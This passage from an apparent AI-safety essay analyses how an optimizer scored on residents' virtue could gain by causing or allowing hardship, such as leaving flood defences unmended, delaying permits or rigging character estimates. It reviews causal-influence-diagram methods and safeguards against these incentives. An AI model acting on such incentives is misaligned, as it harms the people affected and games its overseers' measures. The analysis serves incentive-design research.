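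The curve also may not describe cause and effect, because the study compared different people whose misfortunes weren't randomly assigned. The researchers checked several other explanations and found that people with no adversity weren't noticeably younger, more isolated or less likely to have a job than those with a little. But people with no adversity did score lower on conscientiousness and emotional stability than people with two to four events. Conscientiousness is the study's closest measure of perseverance, so this difference could be a sign of growth. It could also have existed before the adversity, since the study measured personality only once. Controlling for personality made little difference to the main results.

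The outcomes also match the trait poorly, since a depressed shopkeeper may reopen every morning and a contented one may close at the first difficulty. So we can't estimate either *g* or *d* from the curve.

### When hardship seems to help

Animal experiments provide better evidence about causes. Seery and colleagues describe experiments in which young monkeys exposed to an intermittent stressor later coped better with new stressors than unexposed monkeys did. They also cite a study of veterans in which those with peripheral exposure to combat in Vietnam improved on a psychological inventory between the start and end of their service, compared with both those who saw no combat and those who were directly exposed. That study includes a measurement from before the hardship, but the veterans weren't randomly assigned to combat.

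In another monkey experiment, infants that could control the delivery of their food and water were later less fearful and more willing to explore than infants that couldn't. This supports the course more than the flood, because the monkeys benefited from having control and didn't have to suffer for it.

Seery and colleagues draw on a similar theory from the psychologist Richard Dienstbier, who proposed that stress toughens people when it is limited and they have a chance to recover, much as exercise improves fitness but too much damages the body. A demanding course that people can pause fits this description well, but a flood that takes someone's livelihood without warning does not. The flood would presumably fit even less well once residents learned that the council's own system had caused it.

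The evidence on damage varies just as much with the kind of hardship. According to *Neurobiology and systems biology of stress resilience*, only a fraction of people develop lasting problems after a potentially traumatic event. But *Sense of Coherence and Stress-Related Resilience* describes a World Health Organization study of 21 countries in which 38.8% of participants had experienced early adversity, such as neglect or family violence. In that study, early adversity accounted for 29.8% of psychological disorders in adulthood. *The accumulation of adverse life events across the life course* finds that people who experience more adverse events have a higher risk of depressive symptoms, lower life satisfaction and lower quality of life, and that women seem more vulnerable than men. A single *d* for the whole town would hide these differences.

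### Feeling stronger and being stronger

Many people say that a crisis made them better. Psychologists call this *posttraumatic growth* and usually measure it with a questionnaire that asks people how much they have changed since the event. These answers would be the easiest evidence for an optimizer to collect but are some of the least trustworthy.

Boals, Bedford and Callahan (2019), in *Perceptions of Change after a Trauma and Perceived Posttraumatic Growth*, studied 64 students who went through a traumatic event between the start and end of a semester. Because the students had answered questions at the start, the researchers could compare measured change with reported growth. Scores on the usual growth questionnaire were not significantly related to measured change. When students instead recalled and rated how they had been functioning at the start of the semester, the change implied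 by their ratings did correlate with measured change. So people may remember their earlier selves reasonably well and still give misleading answers about how much a trauma has improved them. With only 64 students, though, the study could easily have missed a weak relationship.

Other researchers have also questioned reports of growth after adversity. *Character Growth Following Collective Life Events*, a study of character strengths during the first wave of the COVID-19 pandemic, cites earlier research that compared people before and after an event and found that perceived growth was only weakly related to actual growth. It also quotes a review that found "little evidence for positive personality change following adversity", partly because so few studies had followed people over time. Park and Sinnott (2018), in *Testing the Validity of Self-Reported Posttraumatic Growth in Young Adult Cancer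 Survivors*, write that researchers have yet to show that self-reports of growth are valid. They assessed 83 survivors twice, a year apart, and found that scores on the usual questionnaire were stable.

*What makes a thriver?* cites Frazier and co-authors among those who doubt that perceived growth reflects actual growth. One explanation for these reports of growth is that people in distress comfort themselves by believing they have improved. The paper points out that this doesn't explain why people also report growth after happy events. If those reports are accurate, people can grow without suffering. Otherwise, an optimizer has even less basis for relying on the reports that follow a disaster.

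Trauma can also change the standard people judge themselves by. *Measuring Resilience in Adult Women Using the 10-Items Connor-Davidson Resilience Scale (CD-RISC)* reports that 46.8% of the women who had experienced the sudden death of someone close were in the top third for self-rated resilience, and 11.4% were in the bottom third. The paper suggests that earlier trauma may change how women rate their own resilience when they later face stress. If the council's register relied on such ratings, a flood could raise the entries without making anyone more resilient, which would be another way to push the estimate up.

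None of these studies watched whether people persevered at something difficult before and after a disaster. That is the comparison the council would need.

### What a designer can assume about *g* and *d*

A flood raises an average resident's score only if it is more than one and a half times as likely to build the trait in someone who lacks it as to destroy it in someone who has it. The evidence doesn't establish that ratio for any severe hardship. A designer can reasonably assume that *d* is above zero for floods, but shouldn't assume that *g* is large enough to compensate. A positive *g* is plausible for demanding activities that people choose and can stop, though the 0.08 in the example is invented, like the other figures. The game Ventura and Shute proposed to train persistence would have been one way to look for a positive *g*.

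Suppose the optimizer estimates *g* at 0.1 and *d* at 0.05, but the true values are 0.02 and 0.1. It expects the first flood to add 10 steadfast people to a town of 1,000, but the flood removes 52. After five floods, it expects 637 steadfast residents, but there are about 395. If it observes what people do in a sixth flood, it will see about 54% persevere instead of the 68% it predicted, and an honest optimizer would start to correct its estimates. If it instead asks residents how much they have grown, it may never discover that its estimates are wrong.

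The opposite mistake also does harm, though less. An optimizer built on the assumption that every demanding activity breaks a tenth of steadfast people would calculate that the course changes the score by 0.032 − 0.06 = −0.028, and would cancel it. The town would miss out on 32 newly steadfast residents per 1,000, and probably lose a lot of sport and music as well. So the designer needs separate values for floods and for courses, rather than a general rule that hardship is good or bad for people.

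Leaving the optimizer to discover the values for itself is dangerous. Suppose that, after subtracting suffering, it assigns a 0.3 chance that flooding a resident is worth +0.05 points and a 0.7 chance that it is worth −0.05. The average is −0.02, so it wouldn't flood the town. But if flooding one street of 20 people would settle the question, the optimizer would flood the street, because the experiment loses only 0.4 points on average and has a 0.3 chance of leading to a gain of 49 points from flooding the other 980 residents. The council could learn what a course does much more safely by offering places by lottery to people who want them and comparing the winners with the losers a year later.

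## Reviewing an objective and limiting its hardship incentives

An objective usually has several terms, and any of them might reward hardship. The town's optimizer might be rewarded for acts of perseverance, a trait score and well-run pumps, while also scheduling the repairs that keep the river out. A reviewer can first diagram what affects what, then test the suspicious parts in a simulation, and finally choose safeguards against any hardship incentives they find.

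### Drawing what affects what

A *causal influence diagram* is a drawing of a decision problem. It shows the system's decisions, the chance events that the rest of the world determines, and the *utility*, which is the quantity the system tries to increase. Arrows run from causes to effects. An arrow into a decision comes from something the system knows when it decides.

*Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a system that recommends how many calories a person should eat to get fit. The best amount depends on her physical activity, which the system can't observe. It gets a step count from her fitness tracker and an estimate of her walking distance calculated only from that count.

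Suppose the system could change something besides its recommendation. More exercise would be useful because it makes her fitter, so the system has a direct-control incentive for exercise. It has an information incentive for better tracker firmware, which would help only because a more accurate step count leads to a better recommendation. In the diagram, an arrow leads directly from exercise to fitness, while every path from firmware to fitness passes through the recommendation.

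The system already has the step count, so a better estimate of walking distance would be useless. A reviewer therefore finds the incentives by deleting every arrow into the decision that adds nothing to what the system otherwise knows, then following the remaining arrows to the utility.

Everitt and colleagues also add the person's dirty gym clothes to the diagram. Observing the clothes is useful because they are further evidence of exercise, but dirtying them in some other way wouldn't make her fitter. If the utility is instead her *estimated* fitness, and the estimate takes the clothes into account, an arrow leads from the clothes to the utility and the system has an incentive to roll them in mud. The council adds the same kind of arrow when it scores the optimizer on a register of people's characters.

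### The town's diagram

The 2019 definitions include things that a system would benefit from changing but can't. Under them, a chess program would always have an incentive for its opponent to resign immediately, as Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020) point out in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*. They propose a narrower definition, in which a control incentive requires a path of arrows from the system's decision through the thing in question to the utility.

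Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, keep this restriction and apply it to a system that chooses posts to get clicks. The system can't change the user's original opinions, which affect what she clicks on, but it may have an incentive to manipulate the opinions she has after reading the posts, because it can change those.

For the town, the reviewer starts at the repair schedule and follows the arrows forward.

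| Path from the repair schedule | What it may reward |
|---|---|
| Repairs → flood → act of perseverance → score | Credit for acts |
| Repairs → flood → evidence → job placement → pump work → score | Information |
| Repairs → flood → evidence → register → score | A pushed estimate |
| Repairs → flood → character → register → score | Change in the trait |
| Repairs → flood → suffering → score | Preventing floods |
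| Repairs → repair bill → score | Neglecting repairs to save money |

The narrower definition makes omissions from the diagram more dangerous. If the reviewer forgets that the optimizer can also cause hardship by delaying grants and permits, the diagram has no path through those delays and seems to show that no incentive exists.

To find out why the optimizer would neglect a repair, the reviewer can calculate the effect of each path separately. Let *d* be another decision the system could have made, and let *X* be something the decision affects, such as a flood. The system has an incentive to control *X* if, for every best policy,

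E[U with *X* as it would be after *d*] ≠ E[U],

where everything that doesn't depend on *X* stays as it was. Suppose mending a crack in the flood bank costs 20 points, and leaving it raises this year's chance of a flood by 9 percentage points in a town of 1,000. The table shows the expected effect of leaving the crack, with an act worth 2 points and 1 point of suffering per person where the objective counts it.

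| Objective | Through the flood | Through the repair bill | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act score, suffering counted | +28.8 | +20 | Leaves the crack |
| Honest linear trait score, suffering counted | −90 | +20 | Mends it |
| Honest linear trait score, suffering left out | 0 | +20 | Leaves the crack |

The act score would make the optimizer leave the crack even if repairs were free. In the last row, the flood is only a side effect of saving money. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) connects this kind of analysis to intention, and proves that an agent can intentionally cause an outcome only if the outcome lies on a path from its decision to its utility. Such a path is not sufficient for intention. The last row has one, from the flood through the evidence to the register, but its expected effect is zero.

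The drawing can therefore overstate incentives, as Everitt and colleagues acknowledged in 2019. It shows which paths to check but not how strong the incentives are, so the reviewer still needs numbers. And since the residents get flooded whether or not the optimizer intended it, a review should also look for neglect that barely lowers the optimizer's score.

### When a trial comes before a placement

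The information path passes through two of the optimizer's decisions, scheduling the repairs and later assigning someone to the pumps. The criteria in the 2019, 2020 and 2021 papers apply to a single decision, so they don't directly cover this case.

One way around this is to fix a rule for the later decision and treat it as part of the environment, an approach Everitt and colleagues mention in their 2021 paper. The reviewer has to choose the rule carefully. If the rule gives everyone an office job, a trial seems to be worth nothing. If it puts people on the pumps whenever the estimate for them exceeds 0.65, as the optimizer would, a trial is worth 2.22 points.

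van Merwijk, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *A Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Soluble Influence Diagrams*, have since proved a result for several decisions. Their method repeatedly deletes arrows that bring a decision no information about outcomes it can still affect. If an arrow from a chance event survives, observing that event is valuable for at least some choice of numbers. If it doesn't survive, observing the event is never valuable. In the town, the arrow from a resident's conduct in a flood to her placement survives, because her conduct is evidence of how she would work the pumps.

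The result requires a *soluble* diagram, meaning the system can work out its best later decision without knowing which rule it followed earlier. A system that remembers everything it has seen and done meets this condition. Van Merwijk and colleagues also added the method to an open-source program called pycid, so a reviewer doesn't have to trace the arrows by hand. They leave control incentives for future work, so although their method can identify which outcomes are worth knowing, the reviewer must still check whether an earlier decision could produce those outcomes by causing a flood.

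A council might hope to remove the incentive by deleting all trial records before it fills a job. In *Toward a Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Insoluble Decision Problems*, Carey, Lee and Evans (2024) study systems that forget in this way. In one example, a system sees a coin toss, makes a choice, and later has to name the result without remembering the toss. It can always be right by making its choice match the coin, as long as it remembers that choice. If it forgets the choice too, it is right half the time.

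So a system can use its own decisions to store information for later. The town's optimizer could use the size of each resident's grant to record whether that resident persevered, then check the grants when it makes appointments. For diagrams with forgetting, researchers don't yet know whether the best available criterion can rule out every observation that the diagram's structure shows to be useless. Carey and colleagues prove only that part of the criterion is necessary.

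### Four tests in simulation

Some floods would happen anyway, so the reviewer needs a baseline to count induced trials. The reviewer can simulate the town twice with identical weather. In one run the optimizer has the full objective, and in the other it has the same duties but gets no credit for anything to do with virtue. The extra hardships in the first run are the induced trials. The count should include late permits and broken lifts as well as floods.

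The reviewer then repeats the full run with one change at a time.

| Change to the simulation | Incentive at work if the induced trials stop |
|---|---|
| Give the placement step everyone's true character | Information |
| Prevent trials from changing anyone's character | Change in the trait |
| Replace the register with an honest estimate | A pushed estimate |
| Remove all credit for acts | Credit for acts |

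The optimizer has to take each change into account and plan again from the start. Otherwise it may keep causing floods under its old policy, and the reviewer will wrongly conclude that the change made no difference.

Only the placement step should receive the true characters. If the repair step received them too, while the register still listed everyone at 0.6, the optimizer could predict who was likely to do well. It could then raise a steadfast resident's expected entry from 0.6 to about 0.75 by testing her, which would create an incentive to test her that wasn't there before.

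When the reviewer prevents trials from changing character, courses should keep their usual effect so that the optimizer has the same alternatives to a flood as before.

The honest estimate should start from the right prior, use all the information available to the optimizer, account for the actual difficulty of each trial, and include the failures. Even with such an estimate, a pass mark or a squared score would reward trials. The reviewer should run this test with the original scoring curve and again with a linear score. If the trials stop only when the score is linear, the problem is the shape of the score rather than a fault in the register.

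The simulated residents can be fairly crude, because the reviewer is testing the optimizer's incentives and doesn't have to predict what any real person would do. But the reviewer should try several values for how often hardship builds or breaks character. If the simulation assumes that hardship never builds character, the reviewer can't find out whether the optimizer would flood people to improve them.

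If induced trials continue with all four changes in place, the diagram is probably missing a path. For example, the objective may give credit for how much relief the town distributes, which would reward an optimizer for having more flood victims to help.

### When the tests give mixed results

Removing a real incentive may not stop the trials, because another is enough to keep them going. Suppose the objective gives 2 points for each act of perseverance and also includes the jobs on the pumps. A first trial of an average resident then earns 1.32 points from acts and 2.22 points from a better placement. The table shows what is left after subtracting the suffering.

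| Suffering per trial | Full objective | No credit for acts | Placement step knows the truth | Both changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.54 | +1.22 | +0.32 | −1.00 |
| 1.5 | +2.04 | +0.72 | −0.18 | −1.50 |
| 2.5 | +1.04 | −0.28 | −1.18 | −2.50 |

When a trial causes 1 point of suffering, neither change stops the trials by itself. A reviewer who tested the changes separately might conclude that neither incentive mattered, even though each is enough on its own to cause trials.

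At 2.5 points, either change stops the trials, because such a harsh trial is worthwhile only when both incentives are present. Fixing only one incentive would end the harsh trials but not the milder ones. At 1.5 points, the information gained is enough to justify a trial by itself, but credit for acts is not.

So the reviewer should try the changes in combination and at several levels of suffering. Four changes give only 16 combinations. The most informative runs often start with all four changes and undo one, since any trials that return must come from the incentive just restored.

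### Charging more for suffering

The simplest safeguard is to give suffering more weight. All the trials for one job on the pumps can't be worth more than 4.2 points in total, so a 5-point penalty for a flood's suffering would outweigh anything the optimizer could learn for that appointment. It would also exceed the 1.8 points, at most, that another flood could add through a 2-point act score. A high enough penalty works against all four incentives, and the designer doesn't have to know which one is present.

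The penalty must rise as the optimizer's responsibilities grow. Ten jobs like the pump job raise the limit to 42 points. Neither evidence that is easier to get nor Hurka's comparative principle guarantees that a lower penalty would be safe.

A designer who doesn't know what decisions the optimizer will make can sometimes still find a limit on how much information is worth to it. In *What You Earn from What You Learn*, Berker, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) measure information by the largest factor by which it can multiply a decision-maker's expected payoff, across all payoffs that are never negative. In their example, an inspection can at most double the expected payoff of someone who is deciding whether to buy a car and can't otherwise tell if it is good or bad.

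The same factor-of-two limit applies to a single placement when a resident is either steadfast or not. In the pumps example, we can add 10 points to every payoff so that none is negative. The best choice is then worth 13 points without evidence and 17.2 with perfect evidence, or 1.32 times as much. A designer who knew only the 13 could use the limit to conclude that perfect evidence adds at most another 13. A penalty of 14 points per flood would therefore be safe for that appointment, though much higher than necessary.

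This approach becomes difficult for a whole town. Berker and colleagues prove that deciding whether the factor reaches a given level is NP-complete, so no known method is fast for every large problem. But they give a fast method for cases where the decision-maker can never confuse more than a few situations with one another.

It is harder to set the right penalty for mild hardships. At 5 points per unit of suffering, a broken lift that causes 0.05 units loses the optimizer 0.25 points but earns it 1.32 from people climbing the stairs. The penalty would have to be above 36 points per unit to stop the optimizer from breaking the lifts even for residents known to be steadfast. But if the course in finishing difficult projects is as unpleasant as a broken lift, that penalty would subtract more than 1.8 points for it, while the resulting growth in character earns about 1.66 points over a year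 of weekly scoring. An optimizer that counts only the next year's points would cancel the course.

Someone also has to measure the suffering. If the measure depends on complaints, the optimizer can reduce the penalty for a flood by making it harder to complain.

### Banning induced trials

A ban spares the designer from estimating what a trial is worth. It forbids the optimizer to open the sluice, cancel a permit or break a lift to create hardship.

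A ban on causing trials still leaves the optimizer free to withhold help. Under the act score, it gains 28.8 points a year from extra floods just by leaving the crack in the flood bank. It could also process relief slowly, or answer a shopkeeper's letter a week after she needed the money.

Extending the ban to every trial the optimizer could have prevented goes too far, because the optimizer could prevent many difficulties by stopping people from opening businesses or entering violin competitions. A more workable rule sets fixed standards of care. For example, engineers could decide how soon each crack needs mending and the council could pay relief according to need, without considering virtue in either case.

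The council could go further and take repairs away from the optimizer. This removes the direct effect of its decisions on floods, though it may still influence them through grants or advice to the engineers. A partial version would adapt an idea that Everitt and colleagues discuss for systems that answer questions. Such a system might make its own predictions come true, for example by predicting that a company will go bankrupt. To prevent this, a coin toss decides whether people read the answer and the system gets no reward, or the system gets its reward but nobody reads the answer until the outcome is known. The system therefore can't influence the outcome when it would be rewarded for doing so.

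In the town, the coin could determine each year whether the optimizer schedules repairs and gets no credit for virtue, or engineers schedule them and the optimizer gets the credit. But the effects of repairs last beyond a single year, so a crack that the optimizer leaves in one year may cause a flood in the next, when floods earn points.

### Asking for consent

Another rule would let the optimizer test people only if they agree. This rule permits hard courses and realistic drills, which a ban might exclude. It rules out flooding a street, because some residents would almost certainly refuse. Like the ban, it has to cover hardship that the optimizer allows as well as hardship it causes, or the optimizer will leave the crack unrepaired and wait for the flood.

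Refusing can still harm a resident. Suppose 80% of steadfast people volunteer for a drill, but only 40% of the others do. If the estimated probability that a resident is steadfast starts at 0.6, volunteering raises it to 0.75 and refusing lowers it to 0.33. Someone who volunteers now exceeds the 0.65 needed for the pumps, and someone who refuses loses her chance of the job unless she provides better evidence. People who want the job therefore have a reason to agree to a drill they would rather avoid.

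The optimizer may also have ways to obtain agreement. If it awards grants, the diagram has a path from grants to consent, then to a trial, and then to the score, so the system has an incentive to control the consent that was supposed to restrain it. Separating grants from drills would remove that path, and withholding the list of refusals from the optimizer would stop it from treating refusals as evidence.

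Consent also weakens the evidence, because residents know that a drill isn't a real emergency. The council should accept that loss, but the optimizer will still be uncertain about some people, which gives it a reason to seek other trials.

### Ignoring effects that pass through certain paths

The safeguards so far discourage or forbid hardship but leave the rewards for it in place. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, try to remove those rewards. They call part of the world *delicate* if it is hard to say what we want for it and easy to harm it through deliberate action. They score a system only on effects that don't pass through the delicate part.

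In the simplest example, an agent tries to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns 1 point and the short path earns 10, but a person is standing on the short path, and the agent can push him into the river. An ordinary agent pushes him and takes the short path. The designers then designate his position as delicate and score every action as if he were still on the path. Pushing him now gains nothing, so the agent takes the long path, but it still uses the short path if he falls in for some other reason.

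For an action *a* and a default action *ā*, the score is

U(*a*, with *Z* as it would have been after *ā*),

where *Z* is the delicate part. The designer can predict *Z* by simulating a trusted default policy, by using a simpler rule for how *Z* usually changes, or by holding it at its present value. Farquhar and colleagues treat the counterfactual repair for riggable estimates as a special case.

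In the town, the outcome depends heavily on what the designer calls delicate. Suppose the designer chooses the flood itself, and the default is to mend the crack. The score then assumes the same flooding whatever the optimizer does. The optimizer therefore leaves the crack, because doing so saves 20 points and adds no suffering to the calculation.

Suppose instead that the designer makes only the acts of perseverance delicate. Leaving the crack no longer earns credit for extra acts, but the objective still counts the suffering. The total effect of leaving it is 20 − 90 = −70 points, so the optimizer mends the crack.

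The designer could use the same method to ignore character growth that results from floods while still counting growth that results from a course. A score that fixed the whole register in advance would count neither. After a natural flood, the optimizer could still use what it learned to choose a good pump crew, just as the agent uses the short path once the person has fallen in.

This safeguard works only if harm is unlikely when nobody has an incentive to cause it, a property that Farquhar and colleagues call *stability*. In a simulation of an article recommender, their method slowed changes in users' preferences without noticeably reducing accuracy. But even random recommendations changed the preferences somewhat, because the simulated users became more interested in whatever they saw. A neglected flood bank is also unstable, because it fails even if the optimizer does nothing to damage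 it.

The designer also needs a reasonably accurate causal diagram and a simulator, because real-world experiments generally can't measure these path-by-path effects without further assumptions, except for effects that occur within one step. For perseverance, the simulator would have to model how people would have behaved in floods that didn't happen, which is much of the information the optimizer had an incentive to obtain.

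### Promoting a virtue through acts that express it

A different proposal restricts how a system may promote a value. *Some Thoughts on Virtue Ethics for AIs*, a forum post, summarizes it as "promote x x-ingly", as in promoting peace peacefully. The post argues that a system that simply maximizes its lifetime total of some good trait may seize power to protect that total, and that a capable system will find ways around fixed rules.

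It proposes adding two scores together. The first measures how well the present action expresses the value, and has an upper limit. The second measures how well the system's own future actions are likely to express it, and has a lower limit. The system may accept a slightly worse action now if its later conduct will be much better, but it will refuse some large sacrifices however much good conduct would follow. A footnote suggests a possible third score, for everyone else's future actions.

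Only the third score concerns the residents' virtue. Suppose the value is kindness, and the scores are limited to 10 points for the present action, 3 for the optimizer's future actions and 1 for other people's. Mending the flood bank scores 8 for kindness and flooding the town scores 0. Even if a flood made the optimizer and all the residents perfectly kind afterwards, the other two scores could add at most 4 points, so choosing the flood would never make up for the 8 points lost. But delaying a permit by a day might score 7.5, only half a point less than mending the flood bank. A large enough improvement in the residents' kindness could then justify the delay, and the optimizer would again have a reason to impose mild trials.

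Requiring perseverance doesn't restrict the optimizer much. A system that opens the sluice every spring despite storms, lawsuits and broken machinery is promoting perseverance perseveringly. The council would need the optimizer to promote perseverance kindly, which requires a virtue that governs how it treats people.

*After Orthogonality*, an essay in The Gradient, partly answers this. It treats moral virtues as applying in every activity, so a kind system has to be kind while scheduling repairs too. It also argues that practising a virtue must generally help it spread, as good work in mathematics tends to lead to more good work. The essay uses a couples' therapist as an example of supporting an activity without taking it over. A good teacher or coach for the town would fit this example better than an examiner. But the essay acknowledges that a system devoted to helping one group or activity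 might harm others to do so.

A commenter on the forum post objects that defining a value by the acts that express it is circular. The author replies that the definition starts from a rating of each action. This avoids the circularity only if someone can supply the rating. A system may also learn to exploit flaws in the rating by performing acts that only look kind. The author takes no position on whether ordinary reinforcement learning would produce values with this structure.

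### Reviewing virtuism

Virtuism, an informal forum proposal, tracks people's deeds, infers character from their pattern, and gives bonuses for improvement. The character inferences and the bonuses can each reward hardship in a different way, depending on details the designer must choose.

In the diagram, a flood leads to deeds, which lead both to credit and to a revised estimate of character. A higher estimate leads to a bonus. If the optimizer also uses the estimates to fill jobs, the diagram has an information path too.

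Suppose an act of perseverance earns 1 point and the estimate is honest. The optimizer also earns points in proportion to any rise in a resident's estimate, at 5 points per full point, and loses nothing when the estimate falls. Nobody uses the results to fill jobs. An average resident perseveres with probability 0.66, so a trial earns an expected 0.66 points for deeds. If she perseveres, her estimate rises from 0.6 to 0.818, so the expected bonus is 0.66 × 0.218 × 5 = 0.72 points. If the trial causes 1 point of suffering, the optimizer's expected net gain is 0.66 + 0.72 − 1 = 0.38 points.

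| Test | Expected gain from a trial |
|---|---|
| No change | +0.38 |
| Give the placement step the true characters | +0.38 |
| Prevent trials from changing character | +0.38 |
| Replace the register with an honest estimate, and deduct for falls | −0.34 |
| Remove credit for deeds | −0.28 |

Surprisingly, the trials continue even when nobody's character can change. The bonus is meant to reward improvement, but here it rewards rises in the estimate for people who are only as steadfast as before. Deducting for falls at the same rate solves this, because the expected rises and falls in an honest estimate cancel. The estimate in the example was already honest, so the problem comes from the bonus rather than the register.

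Either of the last two changes stops the trials, so the deed credit and the bonus outweigh 1 point of suffering only when combined. At 0.5 points, either would be enough alone. The designer should therefore make both changes, using deeds as evidence of character without giving credit for them directly.

If the register also misjudges difficulty, the bonus can reward a loop, as the extra reward for the simulated bicycle did. Suppose the register treats every trial as an ordinary flood. The optimizer sets a resident a deadline that nobody could meet, and her estimate falls from 0.6 to 0.18. It then sets two easy deadlines, and when she meets them the estimate rises to 0.66. Her estimate is only 0.06 higher than at the start, but the rises have earned a bonus of about 2.4 points. If residents receive such bonuses themselves, they may give way deliberately, because someone who gives way once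 and then perseveres twice would get more than someone who perseveres all three times.

After the repairs, virtuism still rewards real improvement. A course that raises the steadfast share by 0.032 earns an expected bonus of 0.16 points for an average resident. For someone whose estimate is 0.2, though, the flood in the earlier example improves character slightly more than the course does, and would earn a bonus of 0.35 points instead of 0.32. If the objective counts the suffering, the suffering outweighs that bonus. A path-specific objective that ignored growth caused by floods would remove the incentive to choose the flood, even if someone measured the suffering badly. If the council began to fill jobs from the estimates, it would have to run the placement test again, because the +0.38 in the table was calculated on the assumption that nobody uses them that way.
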